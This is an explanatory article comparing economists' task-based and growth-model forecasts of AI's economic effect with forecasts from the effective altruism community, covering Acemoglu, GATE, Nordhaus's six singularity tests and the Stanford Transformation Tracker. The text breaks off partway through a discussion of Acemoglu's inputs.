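# How economists' models of AI and growth compare with forecasts from the effective altruism community

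## Two ways of forecasting AI's effect on the economy

Most forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will raise economic growth come from two traditions. Economists at universities, banks and official bodies tend to start from the current economy. They estimate which kinds of work AI can do and how much cheaper it makes that work, then add up the savings across all production. The other tradition grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about the risks of advanced AI. Forecasters in this tradition tend to start from the technology. They project how capable AI will become as the computing power behind it grows, then ask what happens to an economy in which machines can do most human work.

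*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, most of them for the coming decade. They range from 0.07 percentage points a year, from the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, to about 30, from GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI. An economy growing 30% a year would be almost fourteen times as large after ten years, compared with 22% larger if it grew 2% a year.

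Twelve of the fourteen estimates are below three points, and the other two are 18 and 30. The 18 comes from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who are academic economists, so the split in the results does not exactly match the split between the two traditions. Acemoglu's estimate, the lowest, is for productivity in the United States, while GATE's, the highest, is for total growth of world output, which was already about 3% a year. Adjusting for this difference lowers the highest estimate by perhaps three points, which still leaves a large gap unexplained.

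### Capability, adoption and effect

A forecast of AI-driven growth combines three predictions in one number: when AI will be able to do a given kind of work, how fast firms and households will adopt it, and how their use of it will affect output. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists and AI specialists, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out that such forecasts always combine a view of AI's capability with a view of its diffusion, or spread through the economy.

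In medicine, AI can be capable, and even adopted, without much effect on output. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the example of AI capable of reading medical images more accurately than most radiologists. Before a hospital can adopt it, someone has to satisfy the device regulators, sort out liability for mistakes and get insurers to pay. Even then, if patients still wait two months for a surgeon, the hospital will treat hardly more people than before, and the effect on output will be close to nothing.

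Professional AI forecasters seem to treat the first two questions separately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites two medians from one survey of AI researchers: 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review attributes the gap to full automation needing economic deployment as well as capability. That probably doesn't explain all 69 years, because one question was about tasks and the other about whole occupations. There is also a gap between adoption and effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that adoption was growing rapidly but the effect on aggregate productivity still looked small. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, so this was only an early test of its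 effect.

Many economists' models give no date for any AI capability. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic published through its research institute, presents a recent example. It uses a task-based model, which treats the economy as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. The user supplies the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much firms gain per task, and how far AI replaces workers instead of helping them. From these inputs, the model calculates paths for output, wages and unemployment up to 2030. The paper presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The model does not predict the year in which AI will match a human worker, because the pace of AI is an input.

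Models of this kind give no dates for AI capabilities, so they don't strictly compete with AI forecasters' "timelines", or predicted dates. Someone could accept Acemoglu's arithmetic and also expect human-level AI in 2032, as long as they thought adoption would be slow. But the models still rest on assumptions about AI progress, such as Acemoglu's figure of a fifth of tasks exposed to AI over ten years.

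### The growth vocabulary

Output growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. It is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). Growth rates that sound small compound into large changes, which is why the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise people to guess how rich the economy will be in 15 years before working back to a rate. Doubling output in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, the economy would be ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. *Explosive growth* usually means growth of roughly 30% a year, which is about ten times the recent rate and would double output in under three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, trace the 30% threshold to a 2021 report by Tom Davidson.

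Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. If a bakery with the same staff and ovens goes from 100 loaves a day to 103, its TFP has risen by 3%. If it bakes more only because it bought another oven, its TFP has not changed. The same forecast looks smaller in TFP than in labour productivity, or output per worker, because higher productivity also attracts investment in new equipment, which raises output per worker but not TFP. Cunningham's table gives one forecast in both units, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD expects AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth.

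The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software instead of to workers. If the bakery has 100 left after paying for flour and spends 60 of it on wages, its capital share is 40%. In standard models with competitive markets, the share also measures how strongly output responds to extra capital. At 40%, adding 10% more capital raises output by only about 4%, so each machine added to a fixed number of workers increases output by less than the one before. If machines could do all the work, the share would approach 100%, 10% more capital would raise output by about 10%, and returns would no longer diminish. Moll and Imas doubt that double-digit growth is near, but they give this as the basic reason an ordinary textbook model can produce a growth explosion.

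How easily one input replaces another is the elasticity of substitution. Formally, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. Take an economy with two kinds of task, each with half of all spending, and let AI multiply the amount of the first by 100 while the second stays where it was. Economists often combine tasks with this formula:

Y = [½·a^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·b^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

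Here Y is total output, *a* and *b* are the amounts of the two tasks, all relative to their starting levels, and σ is the elasticity. Output rises thirtyfold with σ at 2, and tenfold as σ approaches 1. With σ at 0.5, output does not quite double. Even an infinite amount of the first task would only double it, because the second has become a bottleneck, meaning a task that output needs and that is hard to improve. Much of the argument about AI and growth is over which case is closest to the real economy. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates fall on both sides of one.

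It also matters whether AI raises the *level* of output once or raises its *growth rate* permanently. Suppose AI makes an economy 10% more productive over ten years and then adds nothing further. Growth is about 3% instead of 2% for that decade, then returns to 2%, and the economy stays 10% richer than it would have been without AI. Now suppose growth rises to 3% and stays there. After ten years the two economies are about the same size, so a decade of data would not be enough to tell the two cases apart. After fifty years, the first economy is still 10% larger than it would have been without AI, and the second is 63% larger.

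Past general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers mostly gave the economy a one-time boost, according to AI Frontiers. Explosive growth requires the growth rate itself to rise a long way. Economists propose two main possible causes, machines that build more machines and AI that does the research behind new technology.

### Structure, input and prior

Two forecasts may disagree because they differ in structure, inputs or priors. A model's *structure* is the set of quantities it includes and the equations that relate them. An *input* is a number put into those equations, such as the share of tasks that AI can do. A *prior* is a belief the forecaster held before looking at the evidence, and it influences the choice of structure and inputs.

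Disagreements about inputs are the easiest to identify, because if two forecasters swap numbers, their answers swap too. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from MIT's Stone Center, gives an example. Acemoglu used the same formula for total factor productivity (TFP) as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, but with different numbers, and their results differed by a factor of about ten. Entering Acemoglu's values into the calculator reproduces his result.

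The disagreement would appear to be structural if changing only the equations changed the forecast, or if no inputs could make one model reach the other's result. Korinek's own work comes close to providing such evidence. He and his co-authors write that the Anthropic model cannot generate a singularity (output heading for infinity at a finite date), partly because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek also co-wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), whose equations include that kind of feedback. In one of its simple simulations, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere bring a singularity within six years. Both papers appeared in 2026, so a change in Korinek's outlook is unlikely to explain the contrast. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the Anthropic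 model stops at 2030 and leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

Priors are harder to detect. One sign is a forecaster who sets aside the output of a model he helped build. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has written that he does not personally predict average growth of 30% in the United States over the next ten years, citing his longer timelines and his doubts about the model. Another sign is a firm expectation with no model behind it. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan says openly that he expects AI to be like electricity or the internet, a technology that takes decades to have its full effect. Forecasters who expect fast growth have priors too, often a view of history as one long acceleration. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether human-level AI would transform society rests more on such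 beliefs about history than on technical facts. They studied the public debate rather than growth models, so their work gives a reason to look for priors in the models but does not show that they are there.

A better test is to give forecasters the same scenario for AI capabilities and see whether they still disagree. Karger and colleagues designed their survey to do this. If the disagreement mostly disappears, it was about capabilities. Any remaining disagreement is about how AI will be adopted and how it will affect the economy, and forecasters' written reasons may show whether they have a mechanism in mind or are relying on precedent.

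Model structure, inputs and priors overlap in practice. The elasticity of substitution is formally an input, but moving it across the threshold of one changes a model's behaviour as much as rewriting an equation would. Where published estimates fall on both sides of one, a forecaster may use a prior to choose between them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divergence between the two camps largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks, which could be a matter of structure, input or prior depending on how a given author came to that view.

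### Inside and outside effective altruism

A model counts here as effective-altruist in origin if an organisation in that community first built or funded it, whatever its authors think. Davidson's 2021 report qualifies because he wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the community's largest funder. GATE qualifies because Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of Epoch AI, which built it. The estimates by Acemoglu, the OECD and the investment bank Goldman Sachs do not qualify.

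Even so, the two groups overlap, and they largely use the same equations. Open Philanthropy paid for the survey by Karger and colleagues, which included 69 economists and took respondents about eight hours on average. Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, while his co-authors on the 2026 paper about automated research are academic economists, according to the slides for *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025). His earlier report drew on growth models from the academic literature. Benjamin Jones, another academic economist, reviewed it in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* and called it balanced and thought-provoking.

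Some economists outside the effective altruism community also take the possibility of large effects from AI seriously. Karger and colleagues sort the economic research into three schools by how much human labour each expects AI to replace, with Acemoglu at the cautious end, Aghion and Bunel in the middle, and Trammell and Korinek at the other end. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Their review has links to both economics and effective altruism, as an early version came out through Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre with close ties to effective altruism. Mainstream economists have taken up the subject too. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and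 Korinek write of perhaps the most consequential economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution. *Transformative AI* usually means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Most economists are less definite. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports a 2025 poll of leading economists on whether AI would substantially increase the growth of income per head over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46% of the American panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8%, including Acemoglu, disagreed. Olivier Blanchard, who agreed that the increase would be substantial, put better-than-even odds on AI adding at least half a percentage point to productivity growth, which is several times Acemoglu's figure but far below explosive growth.

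Acemoglu is hard to classify. In July 2026 he signed an open letter, along with Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and more than 200 others, that referred to a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Signing an appeal for more research is not the same as forecasting growth, but his published estimate of 0.07 points a year covers only ten years, so it doesn't show everything he thinks AI could eventually do.

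The two sides still find each other's numbers strange. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040* said that a forecast of 10% growth by 2035 would sound insanely high to economists and insanely low to AI people. Yet some of them have agreed to bet on the question. In August 2026 Ben Moll bet against William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, on whether, by the end of 2033, American GDP per head will rise within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). At those odds, the bet is worth taking for MacAskill if he thinks the chance is above one in five, and for Moll if he thinks it is below.

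## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, built a singularity into a standard growth model and then looked for signs of one in American data. He defines an *economic singularity* as a sharp, continuing acceleration of growth driven by computing, and dates it to the point where growth passes 20% a year. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) concluded that it is not near. His model produces explosive growth if information capital can replace labour easily enough, so his conclusion rests on the American data rather than on the model alone.

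### When growth accelerates without limit

The model has two inputs, labour and information capital, which means computers, software and related equipment. Nordhaus counts everything else that goes into production as labour. If K is the quantity of information capital, A its quality and L the amount of labour, output is

Y = F(AK, L)

The product AK is "effective" capital. Twice as many computers and computers that are twice as good have the same effect on it. Quality improves at a steady rate, h. Each year people save a constant fraction *s* of output and invest it in new capital, while a fraction δ of the old capital wears out, so K changes by sY − δK. The growth of output is then an average of the growth of the two inputs, weighted by their shares of income:

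g(Y) = α·[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)·g(L)

Here g is a growth rate and α is the capital share. In this model, computers improve every year whatever else happens, so the long-run result depends on whether α falls, stays the same or rises. That depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour.

If σ is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck as effective capital accumulates. The capital share falls towards zero, and output eventually grows only as fast as the workforce. Output per person stops growing, even though computers keep improving at the same rate.

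If σ is exactly one, the capital share never changes, and economic growth settles at the growth rate of the workforce plus h·α/(1 − α). With a capital share (α) of 40% and quality improving by 10% a year (h), growth is 6.7% a year on top of workforce growth. This is several times the rate in rich countries, mainly because the model treats all capital as if it improved like computers, when most real capital is buildings, vehicles and ordinary machinery.

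If σ is above one, the capital share climbs towards 100%. Labour matters less and less, and output becomes proportional to effective capital. Growth is then roughly

g(Y) = h + s·(Y/K) − δ

and Y/K, the output from each unit of capital, itself grows at rate h. Better computers raise output, a fixed part of the extra output pays for more computers, and those computers are better again. The growth rate therefore rises every year without any ceiling. Output is still finite at every date, so this is a weaker kind of singularity than one in which output heads for infinity at a particular moment.

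### Why consumer demand cannot do it alone

Nordhaus also considered whether changes in what people buy could cause a singularity. The economist William Baumol pointed out that services with slow productivity growth, such as live music or nursing, become relatively more expensive. If people keep buying them anyway, they take up a growing share of spending and slow overall growth. Nordhaus examined the reverse case, in which people shift so much of their spending to whatever is getting cheaper that the fast-improving industries come to dominate the economy.

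Nordhaus modelled an economy with two goods, information and handicrafts. Total consumption grows at the average of their productivity growth rates, weighted by spending on each. The ratio of information spending to handicraft spending changes at the rate (σ − 1)·(h₁ − h₂), where σ now measures how readily consumers swap one good for the other, and h₁ and h₂ are the productivity growth rates of information and handicrafts. If σ is 1.25, information productivity grows by 10% a year and handicraft productivity doesn't grow, the ratio rises by 2.5% a year. Starting from 2% of spending, about the share of computers in 2000, information would reach only 2.6% after a decade, which Nordhaus notes is almost exactly what happened.

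Even if consumers eventually spent everything on information, total consumption would grow by only 10% a year, because the average growth rate can't exceed that of the fastest-growing component. In this model, buying more information goods doesn't make them improve faster. In the production model, by contrast, information capital helps produce more information capital.

In practice, spending seems to have shifted slightly away from the categories whose prices fell fastest. Nordhaus compared changes in prices and spending across 89 categories of American consumption, with data going back to 1929, and found that this tendency reduced the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information and communication services gained share as they got cheaper, but he found no consistent pattern of elastic demand among them.

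### The odds rule and the 70-year simulation

It is possible to work out how quickly the capital share should rise in the production model. With a constant elasticity, and with each input earning what it adds to output, capital's income is proportional to a·(AK)^((σ−1)/σ) and labour's to (1 − a)·L^((σ−1)/σ), where *a* is a fixed weight. Dividing one by the other gives a formula that Nordhaus uses in an appendix to estimate σ:

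α/(1 − α) = [a/(1 − a)]·(AK/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

The left-hand side is the odds of the capital share, so a share of 40% has odds of two-thirds and a share of 80% has odds of four. The formula implies that the odds grow at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker. When σ is 1.25, the multiplier is one-fifth, so effective capital per worker has to grow by 10% a year to raise the odds by 2% a year. When σ is below one, the multiplier is negative, and the capital share falls as effective capital per worker grows.

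Nordhaus ran a simulation with σ at 1.25, quality improving by 10% a year and a constant workforce. Growth stays within a familiar range for decades, then rises far above it after about 70 years. The odds rule explains why this takes so long. Suppose capital starts with a third of income, so its odds are one-half. For its share to reach 80%, the odds have to rise eightfold, to four. Because the multiplier is only one-fifth, effective capital per worker has to rise by a factor of eight to the fifth power, or about 33,000. Quality improving by 10% a year would take almost 110 years to do this alone, but the number of machines also grows. If it grows by 5% a year at first and by nearly 20% a year towards the end, capital's share reaches 80% in 50 to 60 years.

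The 80% mark matters because Nordhaus found that growth passes 20% a year at about that point. In his growth equation, if the capital share is 80%, quality improves by 10% a year and the number of machines grows by 15%, output grows by 0.8 × (10% + 15%), or 20%. Beyond that point the growth rate itself starts to compound, doubling roughly every seven years as the capital share approaches 100%.

Workers do surprisingly well in this simulation. In this kind of model, wages grow at 1/σ times the growth rate of output per worker, so with σ at 1.25 they grow about four-fifths as fast. By year 80 wages are rising by 200% a year, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. Nordhaus points out that this result assumes a single kind of labour. If unskilled workers were perfect substitutes for computers and skilled workers were not, unskilled wages would fall along with the price of computing.

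The date is very sensitive to σ. With σ at 2, the same eightfold rise in the odds needs only a 64-fold rise in effective capital per worker. Quality improvement of 10% a year would produce that in about 44 years without any extra machines. With σ at 1.05, the eightfold rise would take more than 450 years at the same rate of improvement. A forecaster using this model to date the singularity would need to know σ to within a few hundredths, and economists don't agree on whether it is above or below one.

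### The six tests

Nordhaus checked six signs that should be visible in the economy if a singularity were approaching, rather than trying to date it from σ alone. The figures below come from the January 2017 revision of his September 2015 draft, and the data mostly end in 2014 or 2015. The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), has the same title. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* attributes six indicators to it, and these match the 2017 list, although the lab describes the last one more broadly. The journal version is a little more guarded. In its opening pages, which Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, Nordhaus calls the conclusion "tentative" and adds that the tests can give early warning. In 2017 he had written of keeping "a running scoreboard".

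**Substitution between capital and labour.** A singularity requires an elasticity of substitution (σ) above one. Nordhaus lists published estimates ranging from 0.7, for American manufacturing, to about 1.25, for a group of countries since the 1970s. His own estimates for American business from 1948 to 2014 are 1.08 if he assumes that technology has favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. He calls the result ambiguous and writes that "the data speak softly if at all". The singularity model also assumes a steady bias, since all its progress happens in capital, and this would favour the lower figure. But official statistics already count some improvements in computers as additional capital, which weakens the reason for adding a separate trend to the estimate.

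He also looked at information capital separately, because it is the kind that matters for the model. From 1929 to 2015, its elasticity was above one, at 1.57 for information-processing equipment and higher for intellectual property such as software and research. For the period since 2000, however, he estimates only 0.6 for computers, against 1.25 for software. These figures measure how well information capital substitutes for other capital, so they are weak evidence of how well it replaces workers.

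**Productivity growth.** If a singularity were approaching, TFP growth should be rising. Nordhaus plotted it by decade from 1890 and found that it rose to a peak in the 1950s, has been much slower since 1970, and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. He scores this test as negative. He acknowledges that faster growth would not have proved much, because it could have come from something other than computing. Similarly, Carollo and colleagues attribute a recent pickup in American productivity mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

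If a singularity were approaching, the capital share of income should be rising towards 100%. It has risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and close to 0.5 since 2000, so Nordhaus scores this test as positive. He extends the faster trend in a straight line, which reaches 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. (His summary table says "100 years", which would be closer to 2117.) At 0.2 points a year, going from 40% to 80% would take two centuries. He warns that some of the rise may come from housing or measurement error, so it may have little to do with computers.

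Nordhaus expected that, if a singularity were approaching, the stock of capital, adjusted for quality, would rise faster and faster relative to output. The test is negative, because the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960, levelling off in the most recent years. Information capital has grown faster than output, but it is too small a part of the total to reverse the trend.

**Information capital as a share of all capital.** This share has been rising, mostly because of software and other intellectual property, so the test is positive. The share of computers and related equipment, however, declined in the latest period. Nordhaus extended the trend from 1960 to 2012 and found that information capital would not reach 80% of the capital stock within a century. The 80% threshold is less well justified here than in the test of the capital share, because it comes from a simulation of capital's share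 of *income* in an economy where all capital is information capital. The model gives no corresponding threshold for the make-up of the capital stock.

**Mismeasurement.** Hal Varian, then chief economist at Google, had argued that productivity was booming in ways that official statistics missed. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy most information technology, about 77% of it in 2002. If statisticians underestimated how much an airline's computers had improved, the airline would seem to produce more from the same inputs, and its measured productivity would jump. Hidden progress in computing should therefore show up as rapid productivity growth in the industries that use it. From 1987 to 2014, he found exceptional productivity growth only in computers and electronics, at 8% a year, and no general acceleration elsewhere, so he scores this test as negative too.

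Some productivity growth could still go unmeasured in technology that consumers buy directly. Nordhaus puts this technology at about 2.5% of GDP and calculates that missing ten percentage points of its annual productivity growth would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.025 points. This looks like a slip, because 2.5% of ten points is 0.25 points. An understatement of that size would equal a quarter of the TFP growth he reports for 2000 to 2014, so it is harder to dismiss than he suggests, but it is far too small to hide an approaching singularity.

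Two of the six signs are therefore positive, one is ambiguous and three are negative. Both positive signs point to a date about a century away or later.

### How much warning the tests could give

The capital share and the make-up of the capital stock change slowly because they reflect decades of past investment. If a company built an AI system next year that could do nearly all work, neither figure would have moved beforehand. Nordhaus answers that an approaching singularity would be visible. In his model, growth reaches 20% only after the capital share has climbed to about 80%, and he expects the decline of labour to "flash warning signals" long before it is complete.

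That answer relies on σ staying constant. If σ were 0.8 today, more effective capital would *lower* the capital share, by the odds rule. If AI then became a much better substitute for workers and pushed σ up to 2, the share would begin to climb quickly, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier data. Nordhaus accepts that there is no reason for σ to be constant. His tests are therefore better evidence that no singularity was under way in 2015 than that one could not begin soon afterwards.

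Nordhaus's estimates that a singularity is a century or so away have a related weakness, because he reaches them by extending present trends in a straight line, while the singularity hypothesis is that those trends will bend upwards. In his own simulation, the odds of the capital share grow faster as investment speeds up, so a straight line will tend to give too late a date even if his model is right. Extending the trend is still useful as a baseline, because anyone who expects a singularity by 2050 has to explain what will make the line bend and roughly when. But the claim that the next few decades will resemble the last few is a prior that the tests do not independently support.

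The odds rule also makes the recent trend less reassuring. If a capital share of 40% rises by half a point a year, its odds grow at about 2% a year. With σ at 1.25, effective capital per worker growing by 10% a year would produce the same result. On this measure alone, the early decades of the simulation would be hard to distinguish from the American economy since 2000. The difference would show in productivity growth, which was low in the United States throughout that period.

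The economist Robin Hanson, who has written his own models of growth with machine intelligence, took the results as a failure of this particular theory. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that four of six predictions had the wrong sign and that the best estimates of σ are also below one. (He was probably reading an earlier draft, since σ is itself one of the six tests in the 2017 version.) He added that many other economic models of a singularity are possible, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better.

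*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents another route to a singularity. In its model, the economy accumulates data as well as capital, and the data lets machines take over more tasks. Output reaches infinity in finite time, even though additional data brings steeply diminishing returns. Unlike Nordhaus's model, this one doesn't need σ to be above one or capital to improve at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. The result is mathematical, so it doesn't meet Hanson's request for a better fit to the data, but it means that firm evidence of a low σ would not rule out a singularity.

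Nordhaus also sets aside models in which each discovery makes the next one easier, because productivity has not accelerated and such models assume away diminishing returns to research. But if AI began to automate research, technology could grow faster before capital's share of national income had risen much. An economy in which robots built factories and more robots might also grow explosively while computers and software remained a modest part of its capital, and the test of information capital would miss it. Faster productivity growth is the only sign on the list that almost any route to a singularity would eventually produce, but it is likely to appear late.

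Other critics think the model is too favorable to the idea of a singularity. One of Nordhaus's early readers remarked that machines had long been able to fly and calculate without making people obsolete. Nordhaus replied that earlier machines multiplied human work, while a singularity would replace the intelligence behind it. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it to none means the number of pilots no longer limits output. He gave a similar answer to the argument, which he credits to Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, that new kinds of work will appear as fast as machines learn the old ones. He thought this could hold for ordinary automation but would fail once machines took over the job of automating tasks.

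Nordhaus was also optimistic about physical limits. The energy needed for a single calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s computer ENIAC, and he took this as a sign that the use of materials could fall as fast as production rises. But computing is the most favourable example he could have picked. Food and housing have not seen comparable savings, and he notes earlier in the paper that people cannot eat the output of their phones.

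The test results also seem to conflict with a projection by David Roodman, who fitted one equation to estimates of world output over thousands of years and found a curve that accelerates towards infinity. Neither method is clearly more sophisticated. Roodman allowed for random shocks and made few assumptions about what drives growth, while Nordhaus specified a mechanism and tested its parts. Much of the difference in their results comes from the periods they studied. Growth in world output has accelerated enormously since ancient times, but Nordhaus relied mostly on American data since the 1940s, when productivity growth slowed.

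The long-run curve may give too early a date, for two reasons. Acceleration seems to come in spells, so several slow decades make an immediate return to the old curve less likely. And if much of the past acceleration happened because growing populations produced more ideas, falling birth rates remove part of the cause. Neither reason supports the dates that Nordhaus got by extending recent trends, which would also be wrong if AI started a new spell of acceleration.

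### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has turned Nordhaus's idea of a running scoreboard into a website, the Transformation Tracker. Its team includes Erik Brynjolfsson and Philip Trammell, both of whom take the possibility of very fast growth seriously. The tracker uses three of Nordhaus's six tests: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital.

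The team dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It dropped unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes regular figures for it, though the lab hopes to add some from its own project on the benefits that GDP misses. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the team is not sure which way the ratio should move. Firms might build up a lot of capital before automation raises output much, which would push the ratio up. Later, each unit of capital would produce more and more, which would push it down.

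Nordhaus's equations support that doubt. If capital means the number of machines, the capital-output ratio falls as a singularity takes hold, because output per machine keeps rising. If it means effective capital, which also counts the machines' quality, the ratio rises for a long time but eventually levels off, because output becomes proportional to effective capital. Neither version produces the ever-faster rise he was looking for, so the negative result on this test is probably weak evidence against a singularity.

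The tracker's twelve indicators are the three tests it kept and nine additions, some of them variants of those tests. One addition, real interest rates, partly answers the complaint about slow-moving data because rates can respond to expectations. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Rates also rise for ordinary reasons, such as heavier government borrowing. Another addition, the network-adjusted capital share, measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no human labour at any stage. The team also tracks energy use, since a rapidly growing stock of machines would need a lot of power.

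To grade an indicator, the team fits a trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and simulates the range of values that ordinary fluctuations could produce after 2019. It then compares the latest year's average with that range. A value in the top 5% counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20% as contradictory evidence. All other values are neutral. Before fitting the trend, the team converts each share into the logarithm of its odds, because in Nordhaus's model steady growth of effective capital per worker makes the capital share follow a straight line in that form.

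On 1 July 2026, two of the twelve indicators were strong, four were mild and six were neutral, and the team saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". The strong ones were the capital share and the share of software and research in business capital. Real interest rates, electricity generation and two other measures of information capital were mild. Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and total energy use was neutral, and so were both versions of the network-adjusted capital share. In an earlier edition of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab page, when the project was called the Takeoff Tracker, interest rates were neutral and all the other grades were the same.

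If the twelve indicators were independent and only fluctuated around their old levels, chance would put between two and three of them in the mild or strong categories, fewer than the six observed. However, the team simulates those fluctuations around each indicator's 2010 level rather than extending its earlier trend. An indicator that was already rising before 2019 can therefore count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise, and the lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. Both are also updated versions of the two signs that Nordhaus scored as positive in 2017. Productivity growth, which he scored as negative, still shows no break from its recent level.

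## Task-based estimates of AI's effect on productivity

Nordhaus looked in national statistics for signs that an acceleration had already begun. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2025) instead estimated what AI might do for the American economy over ten years, based on the kinds of work it can perform. He put the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) at no more than 0.66% over the whole decade, and at less than 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn.

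He gets the first figure by multiplying four numbers. Other economists have used the same formula with different numbers. Their highest result is about thirty times his, but still far from explosive growth.

### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity raises aggregate productivity by that gain times the activity's share of the economy. Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year, of which $5 billion goes on bookkeeping, and new software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20%. The same bookkeeping now takes $4 billion of labour and equipment, and the country can use the other $1 billion to make something else. Its productivity has risen by about 1%, which is 20% of 5%.

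The theorem lets a forecaster ignore most of the adjustments that follow an improvement in productivity. When bookkeeping gets cheaper, prices change, firms order more of it, and some bookkeepers move to other work. But firms in a competitive economy have already divided up their resources so that moving a little more from one use to another gains nothing. So when the improvement is small, these adjustments add almost nothing to total output, whatever the elasticity of substitution.

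When an improvement is large, the activity's share of spending changes along the way. The share shrinks if the elasticity (σ) is below one, making each further improvement worth less than the last, and grows if σ is above one, making each worth more. At the scale Acemoglu considers, the bottlenecks that dominate arguments about explosive growth have almost no influence on his estimate. With σ at 0.5, the value he uses elsewhere in the paper, an exact calculation from his inputs gives 0.69% instead of 0.66%.

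### Acemoglu's calculation

The formula is:

TFP gain = exposed share of tasks × share of those worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Weighted by wages, about 20% of American work consists of tasks that AI could do or help with. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each one. Because labour is only 53.5% of total costs in the industries concerned, the overall saving is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or a little under 0.07 percentage points a year.

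Acemoglu's first draft had a slightly higher figure of 0.71%, according to the abstract quoted in an April 2024 Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. The difference seems to come from labour's share of costs. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, attribute a value of 57% to Acemoglu, and putting that into the formula gives exactly 0.71%.

The effect on GDP also depends on how much investment follows. Acemoglu estimates that GDP would rise by 1.16% over the decade if the capital stock grows in step with output, and by up to 1.56% if AI sets off as much investment as earlier automation did. He doesn't count the extra output from that added investment as a welfare gain, because people have to give up consumption to pay for it.

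### Where the inputs come from

The 20% comes from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, rate 19,265 tasks from an official American database of occupations. The measure Acemoglu chose also counts what language models could do with software that developers might build on top of them, but it does not account for more capable later models. He excluded tasks he took to be at most half doable by AI and weighted the rest by wages from 2019 to 2022.

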